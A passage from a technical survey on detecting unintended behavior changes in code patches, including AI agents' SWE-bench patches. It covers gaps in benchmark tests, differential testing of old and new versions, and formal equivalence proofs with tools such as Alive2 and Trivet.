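A suite can run every line of a function and still miss a change in its behavior. Here is a plausible one for the shop:

```python
def test_order_totals():
    assert order_total([]) == 0
    assert order_total([{"cents": 500, "qty": 3}]) == 1500
    assert order_total([{"cents": 1000, "qty": 1}], 10) == 900
    assert order_total([{"cents": 2000, "qty": 2}], 25) == 3000
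    assert order_total([{"cents": 700, "qty": 1}], 100) == 0
```

All five assertions hold for the old code and for all four patches. Patches C and D pass for the same reasons they pass `test_discount`. Every total is a whole number of cents (and `900.0 == 900` in Python), and every discounted call gives the discount as a positional argument. Since all four patches also pass `test_missing_qty`, SWE-bench's rule would count all four as resolved.

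Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, searched SWE-bench Verified for gaps of this kind. Their tool, PROBE, makes small behavior-changing edits to the reference patch or the function around it, then runs the existing tests on each variant. Some edits follow fixed rules, such as swapping `>` for `>=`, and GPT-5-mini writes the others. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one variant passed every test.

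This shows that the tests for most tasks have gaps, but not how often the tests miss agents' mistakes. The fixed rules found surviving variants in only 50 tasks. Nearly all the rest came from GPT-5-mini, which had seen the tests and been told to write changes likely to pass them. A few variants may also behave the same as the reference patch, despite filters meant to remove such variants.

Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks to see why the tests had missed the change:

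- In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. One tested a single security setting for a database connection when the fix applied to several.
- In 15, the tests never ran one of the paths through the code that the fix had changed.
- In 13, the tests ran the right code but checked too little of the result. A Django test, for example, checked the contents of some pages but not whether they were `Page` objects.
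- In the remaining 6, the fault appeared only in an environment that the tests didn't set up.

The shop's suite has the first problem because it contains no odd amounts or named arguments. It also has the third because it doesn't assert that the total is an integer, which would catch patch C even with round amounts.

Other researchers have looked for faults in patches that agents submitted. In UTBoost, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra tests, ran them on each agent's patch and the reference patch, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong.

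Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more such patches with a more aggressive method. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code related to the reference patch. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches, and more tests to reject any that still passed. The top 30 agents on the leaderboard had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

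Those submissions date from 2025 or earlier. Vals AI now lists several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that pass at least 95% of the tasks in the two largest difficulty groups. These scores still come from the original tests, so they don't show how many of the newer patches would pass the stronger tests.

Even a correct test can be scored wrongly if the software around it misreads the result. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract test names and outcomes from log files. The UTBoost team found that this parser had produced errors in the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. In one Django task, it stored the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a pass-to-pass test. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted.

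### Damage elsewhere and incomplete fixes

Most of these counts mix two kinds of fault. A patch may fail to do everything the request asked, which is a fault inside D, or it may damage behavior that should have stayed the same, and only this second fault is an unintended behavior change.

Li and colleagues describe an agent's patch that damaged a function it didn't edit. A Django issue asked for a change in how `escape()` encodes text. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that encoding before processing web addresses. The reference patch updates both functions, but the agent changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still decoded the old format. The developers' tests passed because they checked only the output of `escape()`.

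UTBoost's main example is an incomplete fix. To resolve the issue, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in its inputs x and y. An agent's patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both inputs, but crashed when only x had them.

The SWE-ABS team read 100 of the patches their tests had rejected and classed 35 as incomplete fixes and 47 as logic errors. The "logic error" label doesn't show whether the error affected old behavior or new. The 19.8% rejection rate is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cause unintended behavior changes.

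Running each added test on the old code would usually distinguish damage from an incomplete fix. When a test passes with the reference patch but fails with the agent's patch, the agent has damaged something if the test passes on the old code, and the agent's fix is incomplete if the test fails there. In the shop example, `test_odd_cents` passes on the old code, so patch C's failure is damage. SWE-bench sorts its original tests the same way.

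In refactoring, any change in behavior is an error, so intended changes don't have to be separated from unintended ones. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, the tests missed about a fifth of the rewrites that changed behavior.

Wu and colleagues describe another experiment that measured regressions and incomplete fixes separately. UnsatGuided, an addition to an older program-repair tool, generates extra tests from the buggy program and uses that program's results as the expected values. The extra tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. For incomplete fixes, they helped in two cases and made things worse in two. These results are to be expected, because tests that record old behavior protect whatever worked before but can also preserve the bug that the patch is supposed to remove.

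Alonso and colleagues suggest that the two faults seldom occur together, because none of their agent's patches both resolved an issue and caused a regression. Under SWE-bench's usual rule, no patch could do both, because a patch that fails a pass-to-pass test doesn't count as resolving the issue. The result is informative only if they judged resolution by the fail-to-pass tests alone, as their paper defines it.

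### Correct patches the tests reject

Adding tests can also cause a benchmark to reject good patches. After generating the SWE-ABS tests, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which an added test depended on some detail of the reference patch. They loosened or removed those tests before reporting their main results.

They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on the corrections to those tasks' tests being right.

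Developers' own tests can be too strict as well. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. OpenAI later audited Pro's 731 public tasks, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

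The 30% includes tasks whose tests demand details that the description never mentions and tasks whose description contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The 30% also includes tasks whose tests are so weak that they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

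Most of this strictness probably comes from fail-to-pass tests. Developers write these tests to check one implementation of a new behavior, and a different implementation can be just as good. A pass-to-pass test can't require an undisclosed detail of the new feature, because it already passes on code that lacks the feature. The SWE-bench Pro audit is therefore a stronger objection to using tests to check whether the requested change was made than to using them to check that everything else still works.

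Pass-to-pass tests can still reject a good patch if they check something incidental. For example, a test might compare the full text of an error message and fail when a patch rewords it. That rejection is wrong only if no caller reads the message, and the test result alone can't show that.

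## The case for running the old and new versions side by side

A regression test stores an input and an expected result, and somebody had to choose both. But if the old program still runs, it can supply the expected result for any input. A developer who runs the shop's old `order_total` on a million orders gets a million expected totals without writing any assertions. Those orders can include odd cents and other cases that nobody thought to test. When the two versions disagree, the developer has the exact input that caused the disagreement, and anyone can rerun it.

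Comparing the old and new versions catches many more faults than running the new version alone. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) tested 385 patches for memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs; 134 were correct, and 251 were developers' patches with small faults added, such as a negated condition. All of them stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs on new inputs and looking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the faulty patches, while comparing their behavior with the old program's on the same inputs caught 64%. The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Limitations of the comparison caused 29% of these false alarms, and many of the others seem to be changes the developers made on purpose.

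### From compilers to code changes

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method as a way to test C compilers. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and ran the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others', that compiler might have a bug. The team compared results because working out by hand what each program should print would have been impractical. The paper also suggests comparing an old compiler with its replacement and flagging every difference, whether or not the new result is correct.

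Later researchers compared successive versions of ordinary programs. In *Differential Testing* (2007), Evans and Savoia automatically generated test suites for the old and new versions of three programs and found 21% to 34% more behavior changes than regression testing alone found. In *An Approach and Benchmark to Detect Behavioral Changes of Commits* (2019), Danglot, Monperrus and colleagues varied the inputs and assertions of a project's existing tests to expose a difference. Their method needs a unit test that already runs the changed code, and only about 15% of commits in the projects they studied met its conditions.

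Even a test that runs the changed code can miss the change. *Shadow Symbolic Execution for Testing Software Patches* (Kuchta, Palikareva and Cadar, 2018) gives the example of a patch that turns `if (x > 10)` into `if (x > 20)`. Tests with x = 0 and x = 30 cover both branches but miss the change, because the two versions behave differently only for values from 11 to 20.

Their method calculates such values by running both versions together with x as an unknown and checking at each branch whether they could go different ways. Here, that requires x > 10 to be true and x > 20 to be false, and a constraint solver can return a value such as 15. The method searches only for different branches, so it can't detect a change like Patch C, which alters a calculation and contains no branch, unless later code branches on the total. Kuchta and colleagues also had to mark by hand how the two versions correspond.

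Some recent tools use language models to write the test inputs. *Mokav* (2024) gives a model both programs and a record of how they ran on an example input, then prompts it for an input that makes their outputs differ. It found one for 81.7% of 1,535 pairs of Python programs.

### How to run a comparison

Here is a small script for the shop, in which `old` and `new` are the two versions of `order_total`:

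```python
import copy
from random import randint

def observe(function, items, discount):
    items = copy.deepcopy(items)
    try:
        outcome = function(items, discount=discount)
    except Exception as error:
        outcome = type(error)
    return outcome, items

for _ in range(1000):
    items = [{"cents": randint(1, 10_000), "qty": randint(1, 100)}
             for _ in range(randint(1, 3))]
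    discount = randint(0, 100)
    if observe(old, items, discount) != observe(new, items, discount):
        print(items, discount)
```

Every generated item has a quantity, so the script only tests inputs whose behavior should stay the same, and any difference it prints is unintended. It prints nothing for patches A and B. Patch D fails on the first call because the script passes the discount by name. Copying the order gives both versions the same starting data and shows whether either one modifies it.

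In a real project, the first step is to find the functions the edit changed and work out how to reach them. Many are internal, and calling them directly could mean passing arguments that no real caller would. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) follows the calls backward from a changed function until it reaches one that users are allowed to call. For a change to `_run_validator`, an internal function in the Python library marshmallow, it finds the public function `validate`. It then gives a language model the import line, signature and documentation for `validate`, and rejects any test that calls an internal function directly.

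The inputs also have to be valid, or both versions may reject them. McKeeman graded test programs on seven levels, from random characters, which rarely got past a compiler's first stage, to realistic programs that print enough output to make differences visible. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, have a language model write a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search function, the generator produces a sorted list and a target that is sometimes in it. The tool accepts a generator only if the reference program runs normally on 100 trial inputs.

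This requirement keeps the inputs sensible, but as a result DIFUZZI rarely tests error handling. When both versions fail, the tool counts that as agreement even if they raise different exceptions, so a patch that replaced a helpful error with a misleading one could pass. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, count a change in the type of error as a difference.

The choice of inputs can matter more than any other part of the procedure. When Sarker and Lahiri generated inputs by altering the one that caused the original crash, the comparison caught only 10% of the faulty patches. It caught 64% when they used inputs that a language model had aimed at suspected faults in each patch.

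Both versions must run under the same conditions. If they share a database, the first run may change what the second one reads. Hu and colleagues build a separate environment for each version. The tool should record exceptions and stored data as well as return values, but many tools record less. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a function that returns the correct total but saves the wrong one. Sarker and Lahiri instead record the values a function writes to its variables. This can expose a fault that never reaches the output, but it can also flag a harmless variable rename.

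Timestamps, random numbers and unordered collections can make two runs of the same version differ. Hu and colleagues remove timestamps, rerun each test on both versions and discard it if either version's result changes between runs. This avoids many false alarms, but if a patch makes a previously stable function unpredictable, their tool may discard the test that shows it. It would be safer to discard a test only when the old version's result is unstable.

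Noise is a practical problem at Google, where hundreds of teams compare versions this way, often on data sampled from live systems. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), surveyed 117 engineers there and interviewed five. The engineers liked that they could check unfamiliar parts of a system without specifying the right answers in advance. They complained about slow runs and noisy, inconsistent results, and used the method to supplement unit tests.

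The last step is to shrink any input that exposes a difference. McKeeman's system repeatedly simplified a failing program, for example by deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each simplification only if the problem remained. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. For patch C, the same process could reduce a three-item order to a single one-cent item with 1% off, for which the old code returns 0 and patch C returns 0.99.

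### Model-written rewrites of small programs

In the refactoring experiment by Dristi and Dwyer, 19% to 35% of the rewrites changed behavior, depending on the model, even though the models had instructions to return the original code if they couldn't rewrite it safely. The inputs came from a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs. GPT-4 inferred the rules for valid inputs, and people checked those rules.

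Those shares exclude the 830 of 4,368 rewrites that timed out or failed to compile. Some of these presumably broke the program too. Counting all of them as changed would raise the overall share from 26% to 40%. The fuzzer may also have missed rare differences in the rest.

The benchmarks' own tests missed about a fifth of the rewrites that changed behavior, and benchmarks with more tests did no better. APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, missed 22%, and MBPP missed almost the same share with only three. APPS programs are more complex, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the additional tests in APPS may mostly exercise the same code paths. This gap in the tests will probably stay relevant longer than the error rates, which come from models that are now old.

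A language model can also compare two programs by reading them instead of running them. Dristi and Dwyer tested this in the DIFUZZI paper on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. Kimi K2.5, the best of the three models tested, identified every non-equivalent pair that differed by a single small edit. When the second program was a separately written solution, it identified 82% of the non-equivalent pairs, compared with 92% for DIFUZZI. About 14% of the inputs Kimi gave as evidence for those pairs produced no difference. DIFUZZI's examples were all valid because it reports only differences it has observed.

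Sarker and Lahiri's results are more favorable to reading the code. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 79% of the faulty patches without running them, with a 19% false alarm rate. Running the versions caught 64%, with about as many false alarms. But these faults were small artificial edits, the kind that models in the DIFUZZI experiment recognized most easily. Sarker and Lahiri also ran the usable inputs they built from the model's warnings, and about 65% of those inputs produced a difference between the versions.

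### Differences in real pull requests

Hu and colleagues tested DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests from four Python projects, including pandas and scipy. The tool had a language model write about 20 tests per pull request, then measured how many of the changed lines the tests ran. It counted lines in both versions, because a patch that only deletes a check leaves no changed line to run in the new code. If the tests missed some lines, the tool showed the model which ones, along with the test that had come closest to reaching them, and prompted it for more tests.

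DiffTestGen found a behavioral difference in 78.2% of the pull requests. This figure measures how often the tool could reach a change and make its effects visible. It isn't an error rate, because most pull requests are supposed to change behavior. Hu and colleagues looked for regressions in the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. A language model that compares each difference with the pull request's description flagged seven, and manual inspection confirmed five. They checked at most five tests per pull request, so they may have missed others.

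Instructions for reaching the changed code helped much more than additional tests. On 439 of the pull requests, Pradel's earlier tool Testora found differences in 251. Increasing its tests from 20 to 100 per pull request raised this to 277, while keeping 20 tests and adding the instructions raised it to 330. The full DiffTestGen tool reached 350. In one pull request to the machine-learning library Keras, every Testora test failed because the model lacked information on how to import the changed function. DiffTestGen cost about four cents and took 16 minutes per pull request, so it is affordable for code review but slow when an immediate answer is needed.

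Meta uses a related method on its own code, generating tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one (Becker, Chen and colleagues, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, 2026). In the more effective approach, a language model lists ways the requested change could go wrong, writes faulty versions of the old code to match, and then writes tests that catch those faults. Running these tests on the real changes exposed a difference in 7.9% of high-risk changes, compared with at most 3.6% for tests written without looking at the change.

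An engineer still has to judge whether a difference is a bug. Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 differences, and the engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change, so false alarms took little of their time.

### Comparing with the reference patch

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, use the same technique with a different baseline. Their tool, PatchDiff, compares an agent's patch with the developers' reference patch instead of with the old code. The shop shows why this matters. Suppose patch A is the reference and another patch wrongly counts a missing quantity as 0:

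| Order | Old code | Patch A (reference) | Patch C | Missing quantity counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 cents, quantity 1, 10% off | 899 | 899 | 899.1 | 899 |
| 250 cents, no quantity | `KeyError` | 250 | 250.0 | 0 |

Comparing with the old code reveals the fault in patch C in the first row. In the second row, it can't distinguish the correct fix from the wrong one, because both differ from the old code. Comparing with patch A reveals both faults. PatchDiff therefore tests whether an agent's patch behaves like the developers' patch, including whether it fulfills the request correctly, while comparing with the old code shows only what the patch has changed.

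Comparing an agent's patch with the old code gives the same result outside the intended-change region as comparing it with a reference patch, as long as the reference preserves behavior there. If the reference makes an unrequested change, PatchDiff, which compares against the reference, will flag an agent's patch that correctly preserves the old behavior. It will also miss an unrequested change that both patches make. PatchDiff is of little use in everyday development, where nobody has a reference patch yet.

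PatchDiff uses GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other, then runs each test 20 times per patch to remove unreliable ones. Of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't judge the other 51, mostly because the issue description didn't specify the behavior in question.

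Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 damaged existing behavior and three made irrelevant changes, so at least 14 contained unintended behavior changes. In one, an agent had to stop the mathematics library sympy from rejecting ordinary points as "imaginary" when evaluation was switched off. The agent made sympy skip the check in that mode, so it also began to accept points that were imaginary. A comparison with the old code would have caught this too, because the old version rejected those points.

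Agents' patches also more often did too much than too little. Among the 77 patches, Wang and colleagues traced 21 differences to a change made only in the agent's patch and four to a change made only in the reference. The remaining patches handled the same change differently or took a different approach.

### The chance of missing a difference

Suppose a difference affects a share p of the inputs that a generator can produce, and the tool draws n inputs independently. The chance that all of them miss it is

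(1 − p)^n.

If a difference affects one input in a thousand, running both versions on 1,000 inputs will miss it about 37% of the time. With 2,000 inputs, the chance of missing it falls to about 14%, and getting it below 5% takes roughly 3,000. Finding no differences in 1,000 inputs is therefore good evidence against common differences but weak evidence against rare ones.

Patch C should be easy to catch. Its total matches the old version's only when the undiscounted total times (100 − discount) is a multiple of 100. If the total and the discount are both uniformly random modulo 100, this holds for 520 of the 10,000 combinations. The two versions therefore differ on about 95% of inputs, and the chance that three calls all return matching totals is about one in 7,000.

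But p depends on the generator as well as the patch. If every test order leaves the discount at its default of 0, the two totals are always equal, so even a million orders will not reveal the fault. If the orders come from real customers and one in a thousand has a random discount, a test of 1,000 orders will miss the fault about 39% of the time. Patch D is even more sensitive to the choice of inputs, because a generator that always passes the discount by position will never expose it.

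Coverage-guided fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to explore further, which helps when a difference lies behind a rarely used branch. Coverage guidance wouldn't help with patch C, because one ordinary order already runs every line. A thousand uniformly random values would also almost certainly miss the change from `x > 10` to `x > 20` in Kuchta and colleagues' example, because it affects only ten of about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit integers.

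The shop script draws quantities from 1 to 100, so it can never catch the patch that uses `i.get("qty") or 1` and charges for items with a quantity of 0. If the range started at 0, about 2% of orders would reveal the fault, and the chance of missing it in 1,000 orders would be less than one in a hundred million.

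## The case for proving that two versions are equivalent

Running two versions on more inputs lowers the chance of missing a difference, but never to zero. A proof of equivalence covers every input in a stated domain, including those that no test generator would produce. For instance, if we tried to prove that the `i.get("qty") or 1` patch matches the old code for all quantities from 0 upward, the proof would fail, with 0 as the counterexample.

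Formal proof is often impractical because somebody first has to specify what the program should do. *Regression Verification*, an early position paper by Strichman and Godlin, argues that it is unrealistic to expect programmers to specify more than simple assertions, since describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it. As in differential testing, the old program can take the place of a specification. Their later journal article, *Regression verification*, adds that the comparison splits naturally into smaller problems and that loops are much easier to handle when the versions are similar.

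### Which relation to prove

The old program is a flawed specification, since it includes old bugs and whatever behavior the developer wants to change. What a tool should prove therefore depends on the edit:

| Relation | What it requires | Does patch A satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full equivalence | The same behavior on every input | No, because orders with a missing quantity no longer fail |
| Equivalence up to a bound | The same behavior on every input up to some size, such as orders of at most three items | No, for the same reason |
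| Refinement | The same result wherever the old version's result is defined, and anything elsewhere | Only if the shop treats a missing quantity as undefined |
| Equivalence outside D | The same behavior on every input outside the intended-change region | Yes |

A refactoring needs full equivalence, while most other edits need equivalence outside D, the set of inputs whose behavior the edit is meant to change. Refinement, a weaker property from work on compilers, requires the new version to keep every defined result of the old one but lets it do anything where the old result was undefined. In C, for example, division by zero is undefined, so an optimizer may handle it in any way. Neither refinement nor equivalence outside D shows that the new behavior is right.

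Many proofs also leave out termination. *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) defines two programs as partially equivalent if their terminating runs return the same value for the same inputs. By that definition, a function that never finishes is partially equivalent to every other function, so a separate check has to rule out new infinite loops.

### Searching for a counterexample

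The standard method is to search for an input on which the two versions disagree. A tool translates both versions into formulas and adds the constraints that they receive the same input, that this input lies outside D, and that their outputs differ. An SMT solver then searches for values that satisfy all the formulas. If it proves that none exist, the versions agree on every input outside D. The solver may also run out of time without an answer.

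Take patch C and an order with a single item. Let t be the price times the quantity, d the discount, r the old result and s the result of patch C. Since `//` rounds down, r is the whole number for which

100r ≤ t(100 − d) < 100r + 100.

Patch C doesn't round, so

100s = t(100 − d).

The tool adds the constraints that d is between 0 and 100, that the price and quantity are whole numbers of at least 0, that the item has a `"qty"` entry (which puts the order outside D), and that r ≠ s. A 999-cent item with quantity 1 and 10% off satisfies all of them, because t(100 − d) is 89,910, which makes r 899 and s 899.1. The solver might return a different counterexample, but any counterexample shows that patch C changes behavior.

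For patches A and B, s is also a whole number that satisfies the first formula. Only one whole number can satisfy it, so r = s and there is no counterexample.

The result depends on what the formulas include. Without the condition that excludes D, the solver could return a 250-cent item with no quantity, where the developer asked for the change in behavior. If the tool assumed quantities of at least 1, it would miss the bug in the patch that mishandles 0. The tool would also report patch D as equivalent, because these formulas describe argument values but not the names callers use to pass them.

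### Loops

Most orders have more than one item. A loop can run any number of times, but a formula has a fixed length. The simplest solution is to unroll the loop, which means copying its body a fixed number of times. With three copies, the tool can prove that patch B matches the old code for every order of up to three items. Three copies are also enough to catch patch C, but the tool would miss a patch that ignored every item after the hundredth.

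To cover orders of any length, the proof needs a relational invariant, a statement about both versions that remains true each time they go around the loop. For patch B, the invariant is that both running totals match after the same number of items. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first item, both totals are 0.
2. If the totals match after some number of items, both versions add the same price times the same quantity for the next one, so the totals still match.
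3. After the last item, both versions apply the same discount and rounding to the same total, so they return the same result.

The invariant doesn't state what the total should be, whereas verifying patch B alone would require an invariant saying that `subtotal` is the sum of price times quantity for all items so far. When two versions share most of their code, an invariant saying that corresponding variables are equal is often enough, and a tool can guess it automatically. The same invariant works for the sum in patch C, so the proof fails only at the final division, where the fault is.

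### Regression verification

Godlin and Strichman used the name regression verification for proving that two versions of a program are equivalent, and their tool for C programs is RVT. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* gives the basic template, in which a small generated program calls both versions on the same unspecified input and asserts that the outputs match. An ordinary verification tool can then check that assertion.

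RVT starts with the functions that call no others and works upward. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it replaces both with the same placeholder, which is constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. If `order_total` called an unchanged tax module of 3,000 lines, the proof wouldn't need to include the module's code. The effort therefore depends more on how much the versions differ than on program size. RVT also turns loops into recursive functions and replaces the recursive calls with placeholders. This usually fails if the recursive calls in the two versions don't correspond, for example because one version handles two items per call. The later paper's method unrolls the functions so that the calls correspond again.

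Differential symbolic execution, another early method, runs both versions with unknown inputs and summarizes each one as a list of conditions and their results. For the change from `x > 10` to `x > 20`, comparing the summaries gives the whole range from 11 to 20 instead of a single value such as 15, and the developer can compare that range with D. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR*, a 2018 paper, describes a related technique that verifies the input space gradually.

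Charalambous and colleagues help with these proofs by using a language model to propose a contract for each old C function, a short statement of what the function requires, may modify and guarantees. A verifier rejects the contract if the old function violates it. Otherwise, the tool substitutes the contract for the old function and checks that the new version agrees with the contract on everything the caller reads. A bad contract can waste time, but it can't produce a false proof as long as the verifier is sound.

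In a test on 272 pairs of C programs, the underlying equivalence checker never certified a non-equivalent pair as equivalent among those it could decide. It also exposed nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labeled equivalent. But the tool built on the checker doesn't yet let users choose where the new version may differ. It allows differences only where the old version did something unsafe, such as accessing invalid memory, so it suits a crash fix but not a request to round discounted totals up.

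### Alive2 and Trivet

Compiler optimizations suit these methods well because they often rewrite small pieces of code and are supposed to preserve behavior. Developers of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, vet proposed optimizations with Alive2, a tool that uses an SMT solver to check that the rewritten code refines the original. Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound and handles only specific integer sizes, such as 32 bits.

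Alive2 can also time out on simple-looking arithmetic. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing the test (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true". This is correct because the division rounds down, but Alive2 couldn't prove the 32-bit version in two hours. Its solver translates arithmetic into circuits of true-or-false values, which makes multiplication and division slow to check.

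Their own tool, Trivet, proved the same case in under six minutes. Trivet has GPT-5.5 write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. It generates the theorem and the routine parts of the proof automatically, then leaves the harder parts to the model. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. The test set contained 148 LLVM transformations, half of them valid:

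| Transformations | Valid ones Trivet proved | Invalid ones Trivet refuted | Valid ones Alive2 proved | Invalid ones Alive2 refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, fixed integer size | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| No loops, any integer size | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Not supported | Not supported |
| With loops | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 | Not tested | Not tested |

The comparison makes Alive2 look weaker than it is in everyday use, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-size cases because they were too hard for Alive2 to finish within its usual 10-second limit. On the 15 easy valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Trivet's proofs cost $1.47 on average for cases without loops and $2.93 for cases with them.

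One of the loop examples shows what the model contributes. The original code computes n / a, rounded down, and stores it in x. It then divides x by b through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q. The optimized code simply returns n / (a · b), rounded down. The optimized version has no loop, so the proof can't just say that corresponding variables match. The model instead supplied the invariant

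q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. On the left are the subtractions already done and those still to come. Each subtraction adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x / b⌋, so the sum stays the same. The loop stops when x is less than b, at which point ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer.

In the case that Trivet failed to settle, the product x · n replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times. Both give the same result for ordinary numbers, but LLVM also has a value called poison, which marks the result of an invalid operation. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison.

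Trivet covers only integer instructions, not memory operations or floating-point numbers. It supports loops only when the original contains one simple loop and the replacement contains none.

### Proofs for smart contracts

Agents have also written proofs about whole programs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) studied smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. These contracts run as bytecode, a sequence of low-level instructions. The agents proved in Lean that the bytecode of each of 35 real contracts refines a more readable specification of its behavior.

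GPT-6 Astra took between 6 and 35 hours on each of the nine most demanding contracts, and four of them needed no human input after the first prompt. The proof for Safe, a digital wallet with 657 lines of source code, ran to about 59,000 lines and took 18 hours. It used 1.4 million output tokens and about 300 million input tokens, nearly all cached. The proof work ran on two $200-a-month subscriptions within one billing month. Because subscriptions are flat-rate, this doesn't show what the same work would cost at per-token rates.

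Repairing a proof after an edit took much less time. The repairs for four source changes to Safe each took less than two hours. When Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou recompiled the same source with a different optimizer setting, the repair took 28 minutes and the specification didn't change. Proving both compiled versions against the same specification comes close to proving them equivalent, except that the specification ignores computation fees, event logs and the data returned with errors. The repair took 11 hours after a switch to a different compilation pipeline, because the compiler produced very different bytecode.

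When the source changes, the specification may have to change too. One commit added 28 lines to Safe's source and 22 to its specification. Those 22 lines record the new behavior compactly, but a person still has to decide whether they match the request.

Preparing for a proof can also expose faults that random tests miss. In two contracts, agents comparing the specification with the bytecode found a known compiler bug that could leave old data in storage. Randomized differential tests had not caught it.

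### Ordinary application code

Smart contracts are unusually suitable for proof. They are small, with at most 24 kilobytes of bytecode, and they run on a machine that has a detailed formal model. Every instruction also uses up part of a limited budget, so no run can go on forever. Ordinary applications are harder to handle for several reasons:

- **Input and output.** A proof about code that uses a database or a network needs a model of what those systems return and how each write affects later reads.
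- **Dynamic typing.** In Python, the meaning of `a + b` depends on what `a` and `b` are when the program runs, and code can replace a method while the program is running. Either the proof covers all these possibilities or somebody has to state which ones to exclude.
- **Concurrency.** When several threads run at once, the same input can give different results depending on their timing. The proof then has to compare all the results that each version could produce.
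- **Libraries.** A placeholder works if both versions call a library in the same way. Patch A replaces `i["qty"]` with `i.get("qty", 1)`, so the proof also needs to know how those two operations are related.

Poon and Miceli Barone (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, write that current tools can't produce machine-checkable equivalence proofs for languages like Python and C++ except in trivial cases. The smart-contract results suggest that the work of writing long proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. When proofs take less work, it is also more practical to recheck a small, critical component after every edit. But someone still has to define D, decide what counts as observable and provide an accurate model of the language and its libraries.

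Lean can't check whether the model used in a proof matches the real system. Two of the smart-contract proofs stalled because the model of the Ethereum Virtual Machine wrongly returned nothing for long memory reads. A different error in the model could allow a proof of something false.

### Asking a model whether two versions are equivalent

A much less demanding option is to show a language model the edit and ask whether it preserves behavior. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) tested this on 217 edits made by Rope, an automatic refactoring tool for Python. An experienced developer who saw only the diffs judged that 64 of the edits changed behavior. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, taking the majority answer from three runs, agreed with the developer on 84% of the edits. It flagged 91% of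 the edits the developer said changed behavior, and 67% of the edits it flagged were among those 64. Always answering "preserved" would have agreed with the developer 71% of the time without catching any behavior changes.

The warnings led Oliveira and colleagues to report 13 distinct bugs to Rope's developers, who accepted 12. In one, Rope removed a custom `extend` method that converted strings into `Word` objects as it added them to a list. The program still ran, but used Python's built-in `extend` and stored plain strings.

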